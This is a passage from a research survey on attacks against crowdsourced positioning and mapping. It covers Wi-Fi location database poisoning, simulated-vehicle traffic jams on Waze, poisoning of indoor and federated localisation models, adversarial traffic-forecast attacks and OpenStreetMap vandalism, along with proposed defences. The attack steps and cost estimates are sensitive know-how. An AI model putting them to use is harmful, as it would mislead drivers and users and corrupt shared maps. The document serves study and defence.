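For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues chose a university campus, an urban housing complex and a rural recreation centre, where they counted about 65, 24 and 7 mobile devices respectively within range of the access points. At each site they used ten access points of their own that all four providers had already recorded. They then broadcast these access points' identifiers from another place for up to 30 days. Passers-by there unknowingly contributed false reports through their phones.

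| Provider | Rule | Effect | Time taken | After the false reports stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Majority | Most entries deleted, then overwritten | From about day 11 | No site fully correct after 4 weeks |
| Apple | Delete on conflict | All entries deleted | Within 3 days | Still missing after 2 months |
| A-Map | Delete on conflict | All entries deleted | Within 2 days | Missing for 13 days on campus, 19 at the rural site |
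| WiGLE | Every report counts | Entries moved to the false location | First shift within 30 minutes | Still within about 80 metres of the false location after 9 weeks |

By day 11, Google had overwritten only one of the ten entries at the rural site, but had deleted eight others. By day 30, nine of the ten pointed to the false location. On campus, nine of the ten entries were missing or false by day 30. Zhu and colleagues attribute the intermediate deletions to the confidence score that Google stores with each location. They think Google has to invalidate a high-confidence entry before it will accept a replacement.

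True reports seem to have slowed the attack on Google, as expected under the majority rule. However, the quiet rural site was also the farthest from the false location (11 km, compared with 1 km for the campus). The experiment had one site for each level of traffic, so it cannot separate the effect of traffic from that of distance.

False reports prevailed on a campus with 65 devices in range partly because idle phones report rarely. The researchers found that a phone running Google Maps in the background sent a report every 5 to 10 minutes, while one in active use initially sent one every 30 to 60 seconds. If Google counts reports rather than devices, an active phone can count as much as five to twenty idle ones. Counting each device once a day would reduce this advantage, but the phones of passers-by at a busy false location would still count.

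Recovery from the attack was slow. Two weeks after the false reports stopped, six of the rural entries on Google still pointed to the wrong place and the other four were missing. Two access points on campus, the busiest site, recovered in that time. These are exceptions to the statement in the introduction to *WILD Attack* that altered entries showed no recovery for at least four weeks. On Apple's service, none of the deleted entries returned for at least two months, although the access points were still working and phones were still detecting them.

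These results concern database entries, not people's positions. To avoid misleading anyone, the researchers left at least ten untouched access points around each of their own, and nearby phones calculated their positions mostly from the untouched ones. To shift a victim's calculated position, an attacker would have to alter most of the access points around the victim.

### Why the phone preferred the false position

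In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues examined the effect on a phone at a place where buildings weakened the satellite signals. Satellites alone located the phone to within about 115 metres and Wi-Fi to within 12 metres, so the phone normally used Wi-Fi. They shifted the locations in the database entries by 5 km and opened the Uber app on an Android phone. Uber automatically set the pickup point 5 km from the passenger.

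The phone selected the false position because that position's estimated error remained small. Wi-Fi positioning estimates error partly from the strength of the signals the phone receives, and the attack changed only the recorded coordinates, not those signals. The same weakness allowed spoofed satellite positions with a small reported error to dominate an Android phone's combined position.

A comparison of the two sources would have exposed the attack. Treating 115 and 12 metres as typical errors, the outlier test used in Kalman filters gives

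$$\frac{5000^2}{115^2 + 12^2} \approx 1870$$

which is far above the usual limit of 3.841. The satellite position was too imprecise for choosing a pickup point, but precise enough to show that the Wi-Fi position was wrong.

The attack did much less damage on an iPhone, where it deleted entries instead of moving them. The phone fell back on satellites and showed a position about 60 metres off, with an uncertainty circle of around 100 metres. A driver might have trouble finding the passenger but would be in the right neighbourhood.

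The researchers used their own access points for both tests. They falsified the database entries while the access points were off, then turned the access points on for less than five minutes when nobody else was there. They did not order a car. The tests show how the phones and the app respond when most visible access points have false entries, but not how often an attacker could achieve this in a busy street.

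Devices without a satellite receiver cannot make the comparison above. In another test, the researchers changed the database locations of Wi-Fi access points near a desktop computer to Tokyo, and searches for nearby restaurants and spas returned results in Tokyo. Zhu and colleagues point out that a shopping centre could have a commercial motive to make itself appear closer to people near a competitor.

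### The estimate for an entire city

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the cost of an attack on Tallinn, Estonia, but did not carry it out. They chose the city because interference already affects satellite reception there, which makes phones more dependent on Wi-Fi. They found 262,073 identifiers within 10 km of the centre and estimated that the transmitters needed to imitate them all would cost $5,242. They estimated that conventional Wi-Fi spoofing would require at least 40,000 devices transmitting continuously across the city to mislead phones over the same area.

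The estimate shows that equipment costs would not prevent such an attack, but not that the attack would work. It leaves out the phones needed to report the false identifiers, and it assumes that a method tested on ten access points per site would work on a quarter of a million. On Google's service, the false reports would have to outnumber those from a capital city's residents. A provider could also notice hundreds of thousands of access points suddenly seeming to move to one place, even without examining individual reports. Deletion on Apple's service seems the more realistic threat, because the number of true reports made no difference there.

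### Deleting disputed entries

Zhu and colleagues recommend that all providers adopt the deletion rule. They argue that users notice when positioning fails, whereas a majority or averaging rule can give them a wrong position without warning.

The Uber tests support this argument where the phone has another source of location data, since an error of 60 metres is better than one of 5 km. But the iPhone user was unlikely to realise anything was wrong, because the app still showed a position, with a larger circle around it. The argument is weakest where satellite signals are jammed or the device cannot receive them, because deletion may then leave no usable position.

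Deletion also lets an attacker deny service with few resources. One phone was enough to stop Apple from recording an access point that ten others were reporting. Deleting existing entries took three days, even on the busy campus, and they stayed missing for at least two months. An attacker who switched targets every three days could keep about twenty groups of access points out of the database at once. Ordinary satellite spoofing might also remove access points from the database unintentionally, if affected phones report nearby access points with false coordinates.

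The researchers acknowledge that deleting an entry within two or three days may be too aggressive. They suggest that providers wait longer before deleting an entry and restore it faster once the conflict ends. Waiting would protect against brief attacks, but not against an attacker who continues for a month.

They also propose returning to the last stable location if a conflict persists, which seems better suited to the problem. Reports from the original location stop when someone moves house with their router, but they continue during an attack because the real access point is still there. A long conflict is therefore a reason to suspect forgery or a duplicated identifier, and to keep the older location. However, a false entry left in place long enough could itself become the last stable location.

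### Other defences and the providers' responses

Zhu and colleagues also propose that providers hold back sudden or large-scale changes until satellite positions, mobile networks or older Wi-Fi records confirm them. When researchers in the Skyhook study tried to make an iPhone appear to be in New York, it ignored the Wi-Fi position because mobile masts located it in Europe. It did accept a false position 1 km away, because the mobile network was no more precise than that. Such a check could therefore catch a move to another country but might miss one to a nearby street.

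Providers could also give more weight to devices with a consistent history. This would help against newly created accounts but would do little against forged signals in a railway station, because the phones that report them belong to ordinary travellers. WiGLE told the researchers that it already relies on user credibility and on algorithms that flag large anomalies. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless altered its entries from newly registered accounts.

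Tippenhauer and colleagues suggested verifying access points by the imperfections in their radio signals, much as Marata and colleagues' detector tells satellites from spoofers. Measuring these imperfections takes specialised hardware that phones lacked at the time, and an attacker with good enough equipment could still record and replay the signal.

Another recommendation is that Apple return fewer neighbouring access points, because these results help outsiders compile lists of targets. The change would take effect slowly, since outsiders could still use the lists they already have. In one area that Zhu and colleagues monitored, 95.4% of the identifiers present after a month were on their original list.

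The researchers reported their findings to all four providers. Google acknowledged the report and began an internal review, while Apple confirmed receipt and asked for more material. A-Map said it would consider the vulnerability in future improvements. *WILD Attack* does not mention a completed fix by any provider, and the researchers did not test their proposals.

### Signal maps inside buildings

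Shopping centres and airports often need positions accurate to a few metres, which a list of access-point coordinates rarely provides. Many indoor systems therefore store signal fingerprints, meaning the strength of each access point's signal at each spot in the building. A phone sends its current readings, and the system looks for the position that best explains them:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(r_k \mid x)$$

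Here $r_k$ is the signal strength the phone measures from access point $k$, and $P(r_k \mid x)$ is the probability of that reading at position $x$, estimated from earlier readings there. Storing false readings for a position changes these probabilities, so the system may later place a phone at the wrong position.

Collecting fingerprints by hand takes a lot of work, so some systems ask visitors to contribute. Each visitor's phone records signal strengths and movement during a walk, and the system fits the path to the floor plan. Li, Chen and colleagues built such a system on a 135-by-35-metre university floor in *Secure Crowdsourced Indoor Positioning Systems* (2018). After two trusted people had walked the floor 20 times, the system's average error was 2.48 metres.

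They then added fake walks of three types, all with paths that fitted the floor plan:

- An attacker who had never measured the building's signals invented access points and random readings.
- An attacker who had measured them added noise to genuine readings.
- An attacker submitted genuine readings but shifted them along the path, so that each appeared some distance from where it belonged.

Shifting caused the most error for the number of walks used. About 40 shifted walks caused as large an error as the other methods did at their maximum, and the error grew in proportion to the shift. Each reading was realistic, and all of them misled the system in the same direction. The researchers reported that they could cause errors of up to 20 metres.

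Their defence relies on a few trusted people, such as the staff of a shopping centre, who walk through the building now and then. The system first rejects a submitted walk if it contains too few of the access points that trusted people detected at the same positions. It then scores the remaining walks:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{time}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{place}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{place}}$ measures how probable the readings are at their claimed positions, given the trusted walks. The term $\ell_{\text{time}}$ measures how probable the changes from one reading to the next are, since a signal should strengthen as someone approaches an access point and weaken as they leave. Adding the same noise to every reading leaves these changes intact, so only $\ell_{\text{place}}$ reveals it. Noise that alternates between positive and negative lowers $\ell_{\text{time}}$ most. Li and colleagues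 set $\alpha$ to 0.4 because $\ell_{\text{place}}$ worked better overall.

In the main test, the system received 40 fake walks and 2 honest ones in each updating period, plus a trusted walk every second period. With a strict threshold, it accepted no fake walks and its accuracy improved as honest data arrived. The defence worked even though most walks were fake because it compares each walk with trusted data. A majority rule would have failed. The strict threshold would have rejected somewhat under 10% of honest walks. With a much looser threshold, the system accepted fake walks shifted by 4 metres, and the average error settled at around 4 metres.

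The defence therefore limits how far an attacker can shift the readings without detection. It also depends on trusted people visiting every part of the building, and returning when the access points change. A worldwide provider has no staff in most buildings, although survey vehicles like Skyhook's could supply trusted readings from the street.

### Models trained across many phones

More recent indoor systems often replace the stored probabilities with a trained model, such as a neural network. Shifat, Ela and Jahan (2025), in *Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points*, address run-time corruption, in which signals from malicious access points no longer match the readings collected earlier. Their system looks for these access points in the readings that phones send when requesting a position, and reduces their effect on the estimated position.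 They report detection accuracy above 95% for each type of attack tested. With run-time corruption, removing a malicious access point can restore positioning accuracy.

If the training data was corrupt, removing access points does not help, and the fault may stay hidden. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization* (2023), Zhao, Wang and Mao studied backdoors in neural networks that locate devices from signal fingerprints at base stations with many antennas.

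Li and colleagues' defence requires the operator to see every submitted reading. Some newer systems avoid collecting readings centrally because the readings reveal where people have been. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting parameters to a server, which combines them into a shared model. The server therefore cannot compare the phones' readings with those of trusted staff.

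An attacker in a federated system can train on false readings or alter the parameters directly, which researchers call model poisoning. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that false training labels can have little effect in these systems because combining many updates may dilute them. If one phone in a hundred sends a parameter that is 1 too high, a simple average rises by only 0.01. Dilution protects less against altered parameters because the attacker can make the error a hundred times larger, unless the server rejects extreme values.

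*A Trustworthy AIoT-enabled Localization System via Federated Learning and Blockchain* (2024) reports that the system's accuracy at identifying the correct building and floor fell by 7.57% when three malicious devices added random noise to the parameters they sent. Random noise is a crude, untargeted attack, so this figure is little help in estimating what coordinated devices could do.

Differences between phones make detection harder. Two models of phone can measure different signal strengths at the same spot, so legitimate updates also differ, and a server that rejects unusual ones may exclude everyone with an uncommon phone. *SAFELOC* (Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha, 2025) describes a system designed to handle both forged updates and differences between phones. Its largest reported improvements over earlier systems were average errors 5.9 times lower and worst-case errors 7.8 times lower.

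*ARMOR* (Gufran, Singampalli and Pasricha, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, proposes a defence against the poisoning of models that continue learning after deployment. Indoor models need regular updates because owners replace access points and rearrange rooms, but each update gives an attacker another opportunity. A server can limit the damage from any one update by accepting only small changes, but it then adapts more slowly when the building really has changed, and an attacker can still spread a large error over many updates.

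## Simulated vehicles and false traffic jams

False reports took days or weeks to change a Wi-Fi location database, but a traffic map has to show a real jam within minutes, so its operator has little time to check incoming reports.

### From phone positions to routes

Navigation companies publish few details of how they calculate traffic speeds. To study attacks on them, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, built a simplified service with these steps:

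1. Each phone sends its position and speed once a second, and the app matches the position to a road.
2. For each road, the server averages the speeds reported over the last five minutes. It updates this average every 30 seconds.
3. It divides the road's length by the average speed to estimate the travel time.
4. A shortest-path algorithm uses these times to find the fastest route.

Suppose a road is 2 km long and a detour around it takes five minutes. At 60 km/h the road takes two minutes, so the navigation service sends drivers along it. The detour becomes faster once the estimated speed on the road falls below 24 km/h. An attacker can therefore divert traffic by pushing the estimate just below 24 km/h, without having to fake a standstill.

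A shorter averaging period would let the service react faster to a real jam, but it would also include fewer genuine reports, so each false one would shift the average more.

### One slow car on an empty road

*Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) described an attack on Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013, and concluded that such an attack needed few resources. The attack used up to 15 simulated phones, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. They went on to simulate far more phones and work out how Waze combined conflicting reports.

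Because false jams could have misled real drivers, Wang and colleagues chose little-used roads in areas with plenty of alternative routes and ran their tests in the early hours. They continuously scanned for other Waze users for miles around and stopped two tests when some appeared nearby. The scans could not detect people who had made themselves invisible in the app, though the researchers believed few had done so. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

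On three empty roads in Texas, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze display a jam. The car had to travel below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, below 20 on a local road with a 45 mph limit, and below 15 on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. Tests on 18 more roads, in five other US states and British Columbia, gave the same results.

If nobody else drove past, the jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes. It disappeared within five minutes once the measured speed returned to normal. To test whether a jam could last despite conflicting data, the researchers sent three slow simulated cars past the same place every ten minutes, along with two fast ones representing honest drivers. The jam remained for the whole 50-minute test.

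Waze rerouted drivers around a jam only when it estimated that a detour would be faster. The paper illustrates this with a trip, presumably on one of the researchers' own accounts, that Waze rerouted around a false jam.

Google Maps did not show the false jams, but it did show fake accidents, roadworks and obstacles that the researchers had created on Waze, about two minutes after Waze did.

### Extra weight for the majority

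On a busier road, honest drivers contradict the false reports. To find out how Waze handled this, Wang and colleagues sent a slow group and a fast group of simulated cars past one place at the same time and varied the size of each. They inferred this formula from the speeds that Waze displayed:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}} \cdot \max(N_s, N_f) + S_{\text{avg}} \cdot \min(N_s, N_f)}{N_s + N_f}$$

- $N_s$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of slow and fast cars.
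- $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group.
- $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the plain mean speed of all the cars.

With three cars at 10 mph and one at 30, the mean speed is 15 mph. The formula gives (10 × 3 + 15 × 1) / 4, or 11.25 mph. With one car at 10 mph and three at 30, the mean is 25 mph and the formula gives 28.75. In both cases, the formula's result is closer than the mean to the speed of the larger group.

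The effect is easier to see if $p$ is the smaller group's share of the cars and $S_{\text{min}}$ is its speed. The formula then simplifies to

$$S = (1 - p^2)\,S_{\text{maj}} + p^2\,S_{\text{min}}$$

In a plain mean, a quarter of the cars have a quarter of the influence. Here they have a sixteenth. This protects the map from a few false reports, but it suppresses the honest ones once they are outnumbered. Suppose ten honest drivers pass at 60 mph while an attacker adds simulated cars at 10 mph:

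| Simulated cars | Plain mean (mph) | Inferred Waze formula (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.7 | 58.6 |
| 7 | 39.4 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 36.3 | 48.8 |
| 11 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 15.6 |

With a plain mean, seven simulated cars would push this highway's calculated speed below Waze's 40 mph threshold for a jam. Under the formula, nine would not be enough, but eleven would bring the speed down to 21 mph, far below the threshold.

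The formula predicted the displayed speeds on all three types of road, including in a second set of tests with faster cars. However, the researchers could read Waze's speed estimate only when it displayed a jam, and the cars in each group all travelled at the same speed, unlike real traffic. Waze may also have changed its method since the tests.

### A thousand vehicles on one server

Giving the majority extra weight offers little protection if an attacker can easily create a majority. A laptop could run only about ten complete simulated phones at once, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with small programs that exchanged the same messages with Waze's servers as the app did. They ran 1,000 of these on one server, using 2% of its processing capacity and 11% of its memory.

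The 1,000 simulated vehicles moved in single file along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour at night. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the rest of the test, even though all the vehicles connected from a single internet address.

One slow car had already been enough to create a false jam on an empty road, so the more important finding is that Waze accepted all 1,000 simulated vehicles as separate users. If the inferred formula held at that scale, they would have outweighed any smaller number of honest drivers on the same stretch.

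### Real phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video showing how he had created a false traffic jam on Google Maps. The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020) reports that he pulled 99 second-hand phones in a small red handcart along main roads at walking pace. The phones sent their locations to Google, which reported a large cluster of slow traffic. The Next Web reports that the walk took place the previous summer.

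Google replied that it loved to see creative uses of its maps. It also said that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but could not yet recognise wagons (Android Authority, 2020). Weckert's demonstration was an artwork rather than a controlled experiment, so it does not show how many phones the trick requires or how many drivers changed their route.

Weckert's phones reported their true positions and speeds, but Google wrongly inferred that they were in separate cars. In the Waze tests, the vehicles did not exist and every position was false.

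The two attacks therefore call for different checks. Ninety-nine cars queuing in one lane, at about seven metres each, would stretch for nearly 700 metres, while the phones in the handcart were all in the same spot. A service could look for such clusters, which would also help it avoid mistaking the phones on a bus for many separate cars. This check would not catch simulated vehicles that an attacker had spaced like real traffic.

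Real phones also cost money and someone has to take them to the street, whereas an operator can simulate phones in any city from home. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) attribute the growing threat to advances in virtualisation and software-defined radio.

### Links between phones that have met

A simulated vehicle can claim any position, but it cannot pick up a radio signal there. Wang and colleagues base their proposed defence on this difference:

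1. When two users appear to be within about 80 metres of each other, the service asks one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name.
2. The other phone reports the name it receives. If the name is correct, the service records a link between the two accounts, which grows stronger each time they meet.
3. The service also links accounts to a few trusted places, such as cafés whose public Wi-Fi it knows. Over time, the links form a graph of which devices have met.
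4. An algorithm called SybilRank spreads trust through the graph from the trusted places. The service treats the accounts with the lowest scores as simulated.

An attacker can make simulated vehicles confirm meetings with each other, since the attacker controls both sides. But they can connect to the rest of the graph only through real phones that the attacker carries around. In the version for this graph, each device passes its trust to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of their links:

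$$T_{k+1}(v) = \sum_u T_k(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{d_u}, \qquad \text{score}(v) = \frac{T(v)}{d_v}$$

Here $T_k(v)$ is the trust that device $v$ holds after $k$ steps, $w_{uv}$ is the strength of the link between $u$ and $v$, and $d_u$ is the total strength of $u$'s links. Dividing by $d_v$ stops a device from scoring well just because it has many links. The number of steps must be small, because if trust kept spreading, it would eventually reach the simulated vehicles too, and the scores would even out.

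The researchers tested the radio exchange with phones in real cars. At highway speeds, it succeeded 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

The detection method was tested only in simulation, with 10,000 honest users, 1,000 simulated vehicles and ten trusted places. When the attacker used one real phone to connect the vehicles to the graph, a randomly chosen simulated vehicle scored lower than a randomly chosen honest user more than 98% of the time. This held even after the attacker had made 50,000 links to honest users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce the figure to 50%, the level expected by chance. The method was less accurate for small fleets, at 90% with 20 simulated vehicles and one real phone.

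Even with a good ranking, the service must decide how many accounts to flag. In one analysis, the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of all 11,000 accounts, or 1,100. Only 1,000 accounts were simulated, so at least 100 of those flagged would belong to honest users. Even a 1% false positive rate would affect half a million people on a service with 50 million users.

Some blocked accounts would belong to new users who had not yet met anyone. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the work, suggests temporarily giving such accounts less weight in traffic estimates instead of blocking them. It also tests a second detection algorithm, which ranked pairs correctly more than 90% of the time against an attacker with one real phone and more than 80% against one with 100.

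The simulated meetings followed a general statistical model of how people encounter each other, and the researchers warn that results could differ between cities. In rural areas, where a single false car can create a jam, users would meet less often and take longer to earn trust. A link shows only that two phones were once near each other, so an attacker could earn trust with a real phone and later send false positions from its account. The defence would limit how many such accounts one person could maintain, but would not verify individual reports.

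The loss of privacy would probably be substantial, although the researchers say little about it. The service would hold a record of which users had been near each other, perhaps for months. Bystanders could not identify a phone from its broadcast name, which is random and changes, but the operator could still see the whole graph of encounters. Adoption is another obstacle, because the method needs many users who let the app switch on their phone's Wi-Fi hotspot in the background, and it would offer little benefit until enough of them had met.

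Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, compare GPS paths and group similar ones to find simulated vehicles among cars that exchange messages directly. They report a 99% detection rate in areas with little traffic. Honest drivers in the same queue also follow nearly identical paths, which the researchers say causes many false alarms in earlier detectors. An attacker can also make simulated vehicles harder to detect by copying real movements. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes an attack that captures messages from nearby cars and resends them under forged identities.

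### What Waze changed and what services check now

Waze responded mainly to another attack in the same research, which used simulated vehicles to follow real people through the app's display of nearby drivers. Wang and colleagues report that by October 2015, the app sent a user's position only while the user was driving. After press coverage in April 2016, Waze encoded the app's messages to make them harder to read, but the researchers decoded them within a day. Waze then required verification by text message before it would show identifying details of nearby users. The researchers passed this check with a temporary phone number.

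Waze also removed a permanent identifier from its data, which made it much harder to follow someone from one trip to the next. None of these changes let Waze verify that a reported position was real. According to Sophos, Waze said in 2016 that no similar attacks had occurred in the real world without the participants' knowledge.

Söderhäll and colleagues cite recent attacks that misled both Google Maps and Waze, and write that, to the best of their knowledge, commercial services have not yet adopted any method to prevent or detect simulated users. The companies may have secret checks. It is unclear whether the attacks of 2016 would still work, because there is no known independent test of a live service from 2025 or 2026 and no known current statement from Google or Waze about how they detect simulated phones.

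### The effect on a simulated city

Söderhäll and colleagues used a traffic simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours, because testing the effect on real drivers would have meant misleading them. Half the vehicles used the simplified navigation service. They then fed the service reports from simulated slow cars on roads that many of the fastest routes shared.

When the false cars equalled 3% of the service's users, average travel time rose by up to 20%. For drivers who avoided the attacked roads, the researchers compared only the changed part of the route, so the increase probably applies to those detours and not to whole journeys.

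Such a small share of false cars can have a large effect because the attacker can concentrate them. If the service has 1,000 active users, 3% is 30 cars, which can easily outnumber the honest drivers on one street. The attack had less effect on roads with more honest users. It worked best when the false cars reported the lowest possible speed on several important roads at once.

The simulated service took a plain average and kept no historical speeds. A commercial service that used both a majority rule and past traffic should resist small attacks better, but the simulation did not measure by how much.

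### False slowdowns in learned forecasts

Unlike an average, a trained model's forecast can fall below the lowest speed reported. Zhang (2026) shows this in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* by corrupting readings from fixed road sensors in California at run time.

In one example, motorway traffic was moving at 68 mph. Zhang lowered the readings from five neighbouring sensors to about 59 mph, with smaller changes at the sensors around them. The forecast for those five sensors fell to 31 mph. The false readings resembled the start of a real jam, and the model predicted that one would develop.

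| Forecasting model | Predicted speed (mph) | Time for five miles (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| True speed, for comparison | 68.1 | 4.4 |
| No defence | 31 | 9.7 |
| Trained on examples of this attack | 53.9 | 5.6 |
| With Zhang's detector added | 60.3 | 5.0 |

Zhang tested five types of forecasting model on three sets of sensor data and found large errors on the targeted roads in all of them. As with other targeted attacks, the error across the whole road network barely changed.

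Most of these tests assumed that the attacker knew the model completely, but keeping the model secret offers limited protection. False readings designed on a substitute model also worked, though less well. Choosing which sensors to falsify by how many others they connected to, which anyone can see from a road map, caused the largest errors in three of four comparisons.

The usual defence is to train the model on manipulated examples so that it tolerates them. Zhang found that training on small, arbitrary changes to the readings gave little protection against false readings that resemble real congestion, and sometimes made the errors larger. A model that learns to ignore every gradual slowdown would also miss real traffic jams.

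Zhang's detector compares each sensor with those upstream and downstream, and checks whether its speed readings change realistically over time. It passes a suspicion score to the forecasting model, which can then rely more on neighbouring sensors. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and data, this reduced the error more than training on the attack alone. The detector flagged 62% to 100% of manipulated readings and none of the slowest quarter of genuine ones.

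Errors remained large even with the detector. For one model on data from the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error on the targeted roads was about 2 mph without an attack, 41 mph under attack, and 12 mph under attack with the detector. The detector also depends on uncorrupted readings from neighbouring sensors. When Zhang extended the false readings from the sensors next to the target to those three steps away, another model's error rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph despite the detector.

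Extending the attack to more fixed sensors requires physical or network access to each one, whereas extending it with phone data would only require more simulated vehicles. Zhang did not test this, but the result suggests that comparing neighbouring roads would be less reliable for a service that cannot limit simulated users.

False speeds can also affect forecasts through training. Zhang cites a 2025 study which found that poisoned training data designed for one traffic-forecasting model could also mislead others. A related paper by the same four researchers and a fifth, *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows how an attacker can steer a transport model towards a chosen result by making small changes to its training data. It demonstrates the method on a model that detects lane changes, and assumes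 that the attacker knows both the model and all its training data. Someone who sends false reports to a navigation service would know much less, but the reports could still enter its training data if the company stored them as past traffic.

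## False edits to shared maps

A false jam on Waze disappeared about half an hour after the simulated cars had gone, but a false entry in a road map does not expire on its own. Companies that copy the map may also keep the entry after volunteers have removed it from the original.

### How an edit is published and copied

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free world map that volunteers edit. It consists of nodes (points), ways (lines made of nodes, such as roads) and relations (groups of nodes and ways, such as national borders). Tags describe these objects, for example by marking a road as one-way or a path as private. An edit creates, modifies or deletes an object, and users submit edits in batches called changesets.

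Anyone with an account can submit a set of edits, called a changeset, to OpenStreetMap (OSM), and it takes effect without prior approval. OSM had more than 7.6 million contributors in June 2021. Volunteers who find a harmful change can revert it by restoring the earlier version. Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022) noted in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* that OSM had no automatic mechanism for detecting vandalism.

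Google Maps users suggest changes, and Google decides whether to publish them. According to Google's *Maps user-generated content policy*, machine-learning software scans contributions for suspicious activity and either removes suspicious ones or passes them to trained reviewers. Google can also suspend contributions for a place or area.

Many other products contain copies of these maps. Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to apps, said in 2018 that it combined more than 130 datasets, including OSM. A false label could therefore pass from OSM to Mapbox and then to a bicycle-hire app. Researchers also use volunteer maps as training labels for models. Reverting a false edit corrects only the original map, and each copy stays wrong until its owner fetches the data again and publishes the correction.

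Other websites also use Google's map data. In August 2026, Google relabelled Lake Ontario "Lake America" for users in the United States after the US government changed the name in its own database. Crellin (2026) reported in *Google Maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' in US* that the new name also appeared on some Canadian government websites that take map data from Google. This was an official renaming, but a vandal's label could spread the same way.

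### New York, August 2018

In August 2018 an OSM user gave New York City and several of its landmarks names taken from neo-Nazi memes. Volunteers quickly reverted the edits and blocked the user. Twenty days later, people who opened Snapchat, Citi Bike or Foursquare saw an antisemitic name where the city's should have been. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) gives the dates:

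| Date | OpenStreetMap | Mapbox |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | A user renames the city, and volunteers soon revert the edit | The edit enters the review process |
| 16 August | Correct name | Software flags the edit, but a human reviewer approves it by mistake |
| 30 August | Correct name | The false name appears on the public map, and Mapbox removes it within hours |

The vandal had attempted more than 80 changes. Mapbox's software quarantined all of them for human review, and only one went live, according to Villarreal's *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (2018). Inman's *Map service used by StreetEasy briefly vandalized with slur* (2018) reports that the review process did not mark the word "Jew" in the false name as an additional risk because it is common in valid labels.

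Reviewers were also likely to make mistakes because vandalism was so rare. Inman reports that Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes on an average day and blocked around 50 cases of vandalism. That is about one in 1,400, so a reviewer who approved everything would almost always be right. Mapbox's slides for the State of the Map conference, *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018), claim that reviewers were more than 99% accurate in selected cases. Even at that rate, reviewers could make up to ten mistakes in 1,000 flagged changes, which a second check would need to catch.

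Mapbox blamed human error. In *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Gundersen, the company's chief executive, announced that it had suspended the system that divided reviews into small tasks. OpenStreetMap (OSM) had already corrected the name when Mapbox's software flagged the edit, so comparing each approved edit with the current OSM record just before publication would have stopped this one, whatever the reviewer had decided.

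The false name was visible for about four hours, according to VentureBeat's *Mapbox removes antisemitic edit, says vandal made other attempts*, while Villarreal's report gives less than an hour. Gundersen wrote that his team removed it within an hour of discovering it, which may explain the difference. According to TechSpot (2018), a representative of OSM's Data Working Group, the volunteers who handle vandalism and disputes, said that services using an old copy could still show the wrong name.

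OSM has had the same problem with its own copies. The website displays map images called tiles, which software redraws when the data changes. During a wave of vandalism in 2023, some tiles kept showing false names for longer than users expected, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2023*. Technical changes later that year reduced the delay.

### Offensive names and false roads

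Anyone who opens a map can notice an offensive city name, but the name does not affect routes. Routing software uses the shapes of roads, the connections between them and tags such as one-way restrictions.

| False edit | What a user sees | Effect on routes |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive name for a square | An obviously wrong label | None, unless someone searches for the square by name |
| A road that does not exist | One more road | May direct drivers to a dead end |
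| A real road marked private | Little or no change | Sends drivers around it |
| A reversed one-way street | Perhaps a small arrow | Causes a detour or directs drivers against traffic |

Suppose a town has two bridges, and using the second adds 12 km to a trip. A single false tag marking the first bridge as closed would send every driver who relied on the map to the second. Few would suspect the map, because bridges do close. This kind of vandalism could therefore be more common than reports suggest.

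In 2010 a vandal created a fake town called "West Harrisburg" in OpenStreetMap, with GPS traces for non-existent streets across farms and forests, according to TechSpot. Tempelmeier and Demidova mention that players of *Pokémon Go*, a game that uses OpenStreetMap data, added false features to gain an advantage.

People who want to keep hikers off a path have an obvious motive to falsely mark it as closed. The hiking app Komoot lets users upload walks, but rejects those that use paths marked private in OpenStreetMap. The OpenStreetMap Foundation says that landowners and park managers frequently make dubious claims about access, and that some insist on deleting paths that are clearly visible in aerial images. If a landowner deletes such a path, hikers can no longer find it on the map, even though it still exists.

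A name can also do harm without being offensive. In 2026 someone renamed the Othman Faraj School in Kirkuk, northern Iraq, "Iranian Consulate" on Google Maps. Shafaq News' *When maps lie* reports that parents feared the label would make the school a target and rushed to collect their children. Security experts told the outlet that armed forces rely on their own intelligence and would not choose a target from a public map, but the parents' fear was reasonable, and it caused the harm.

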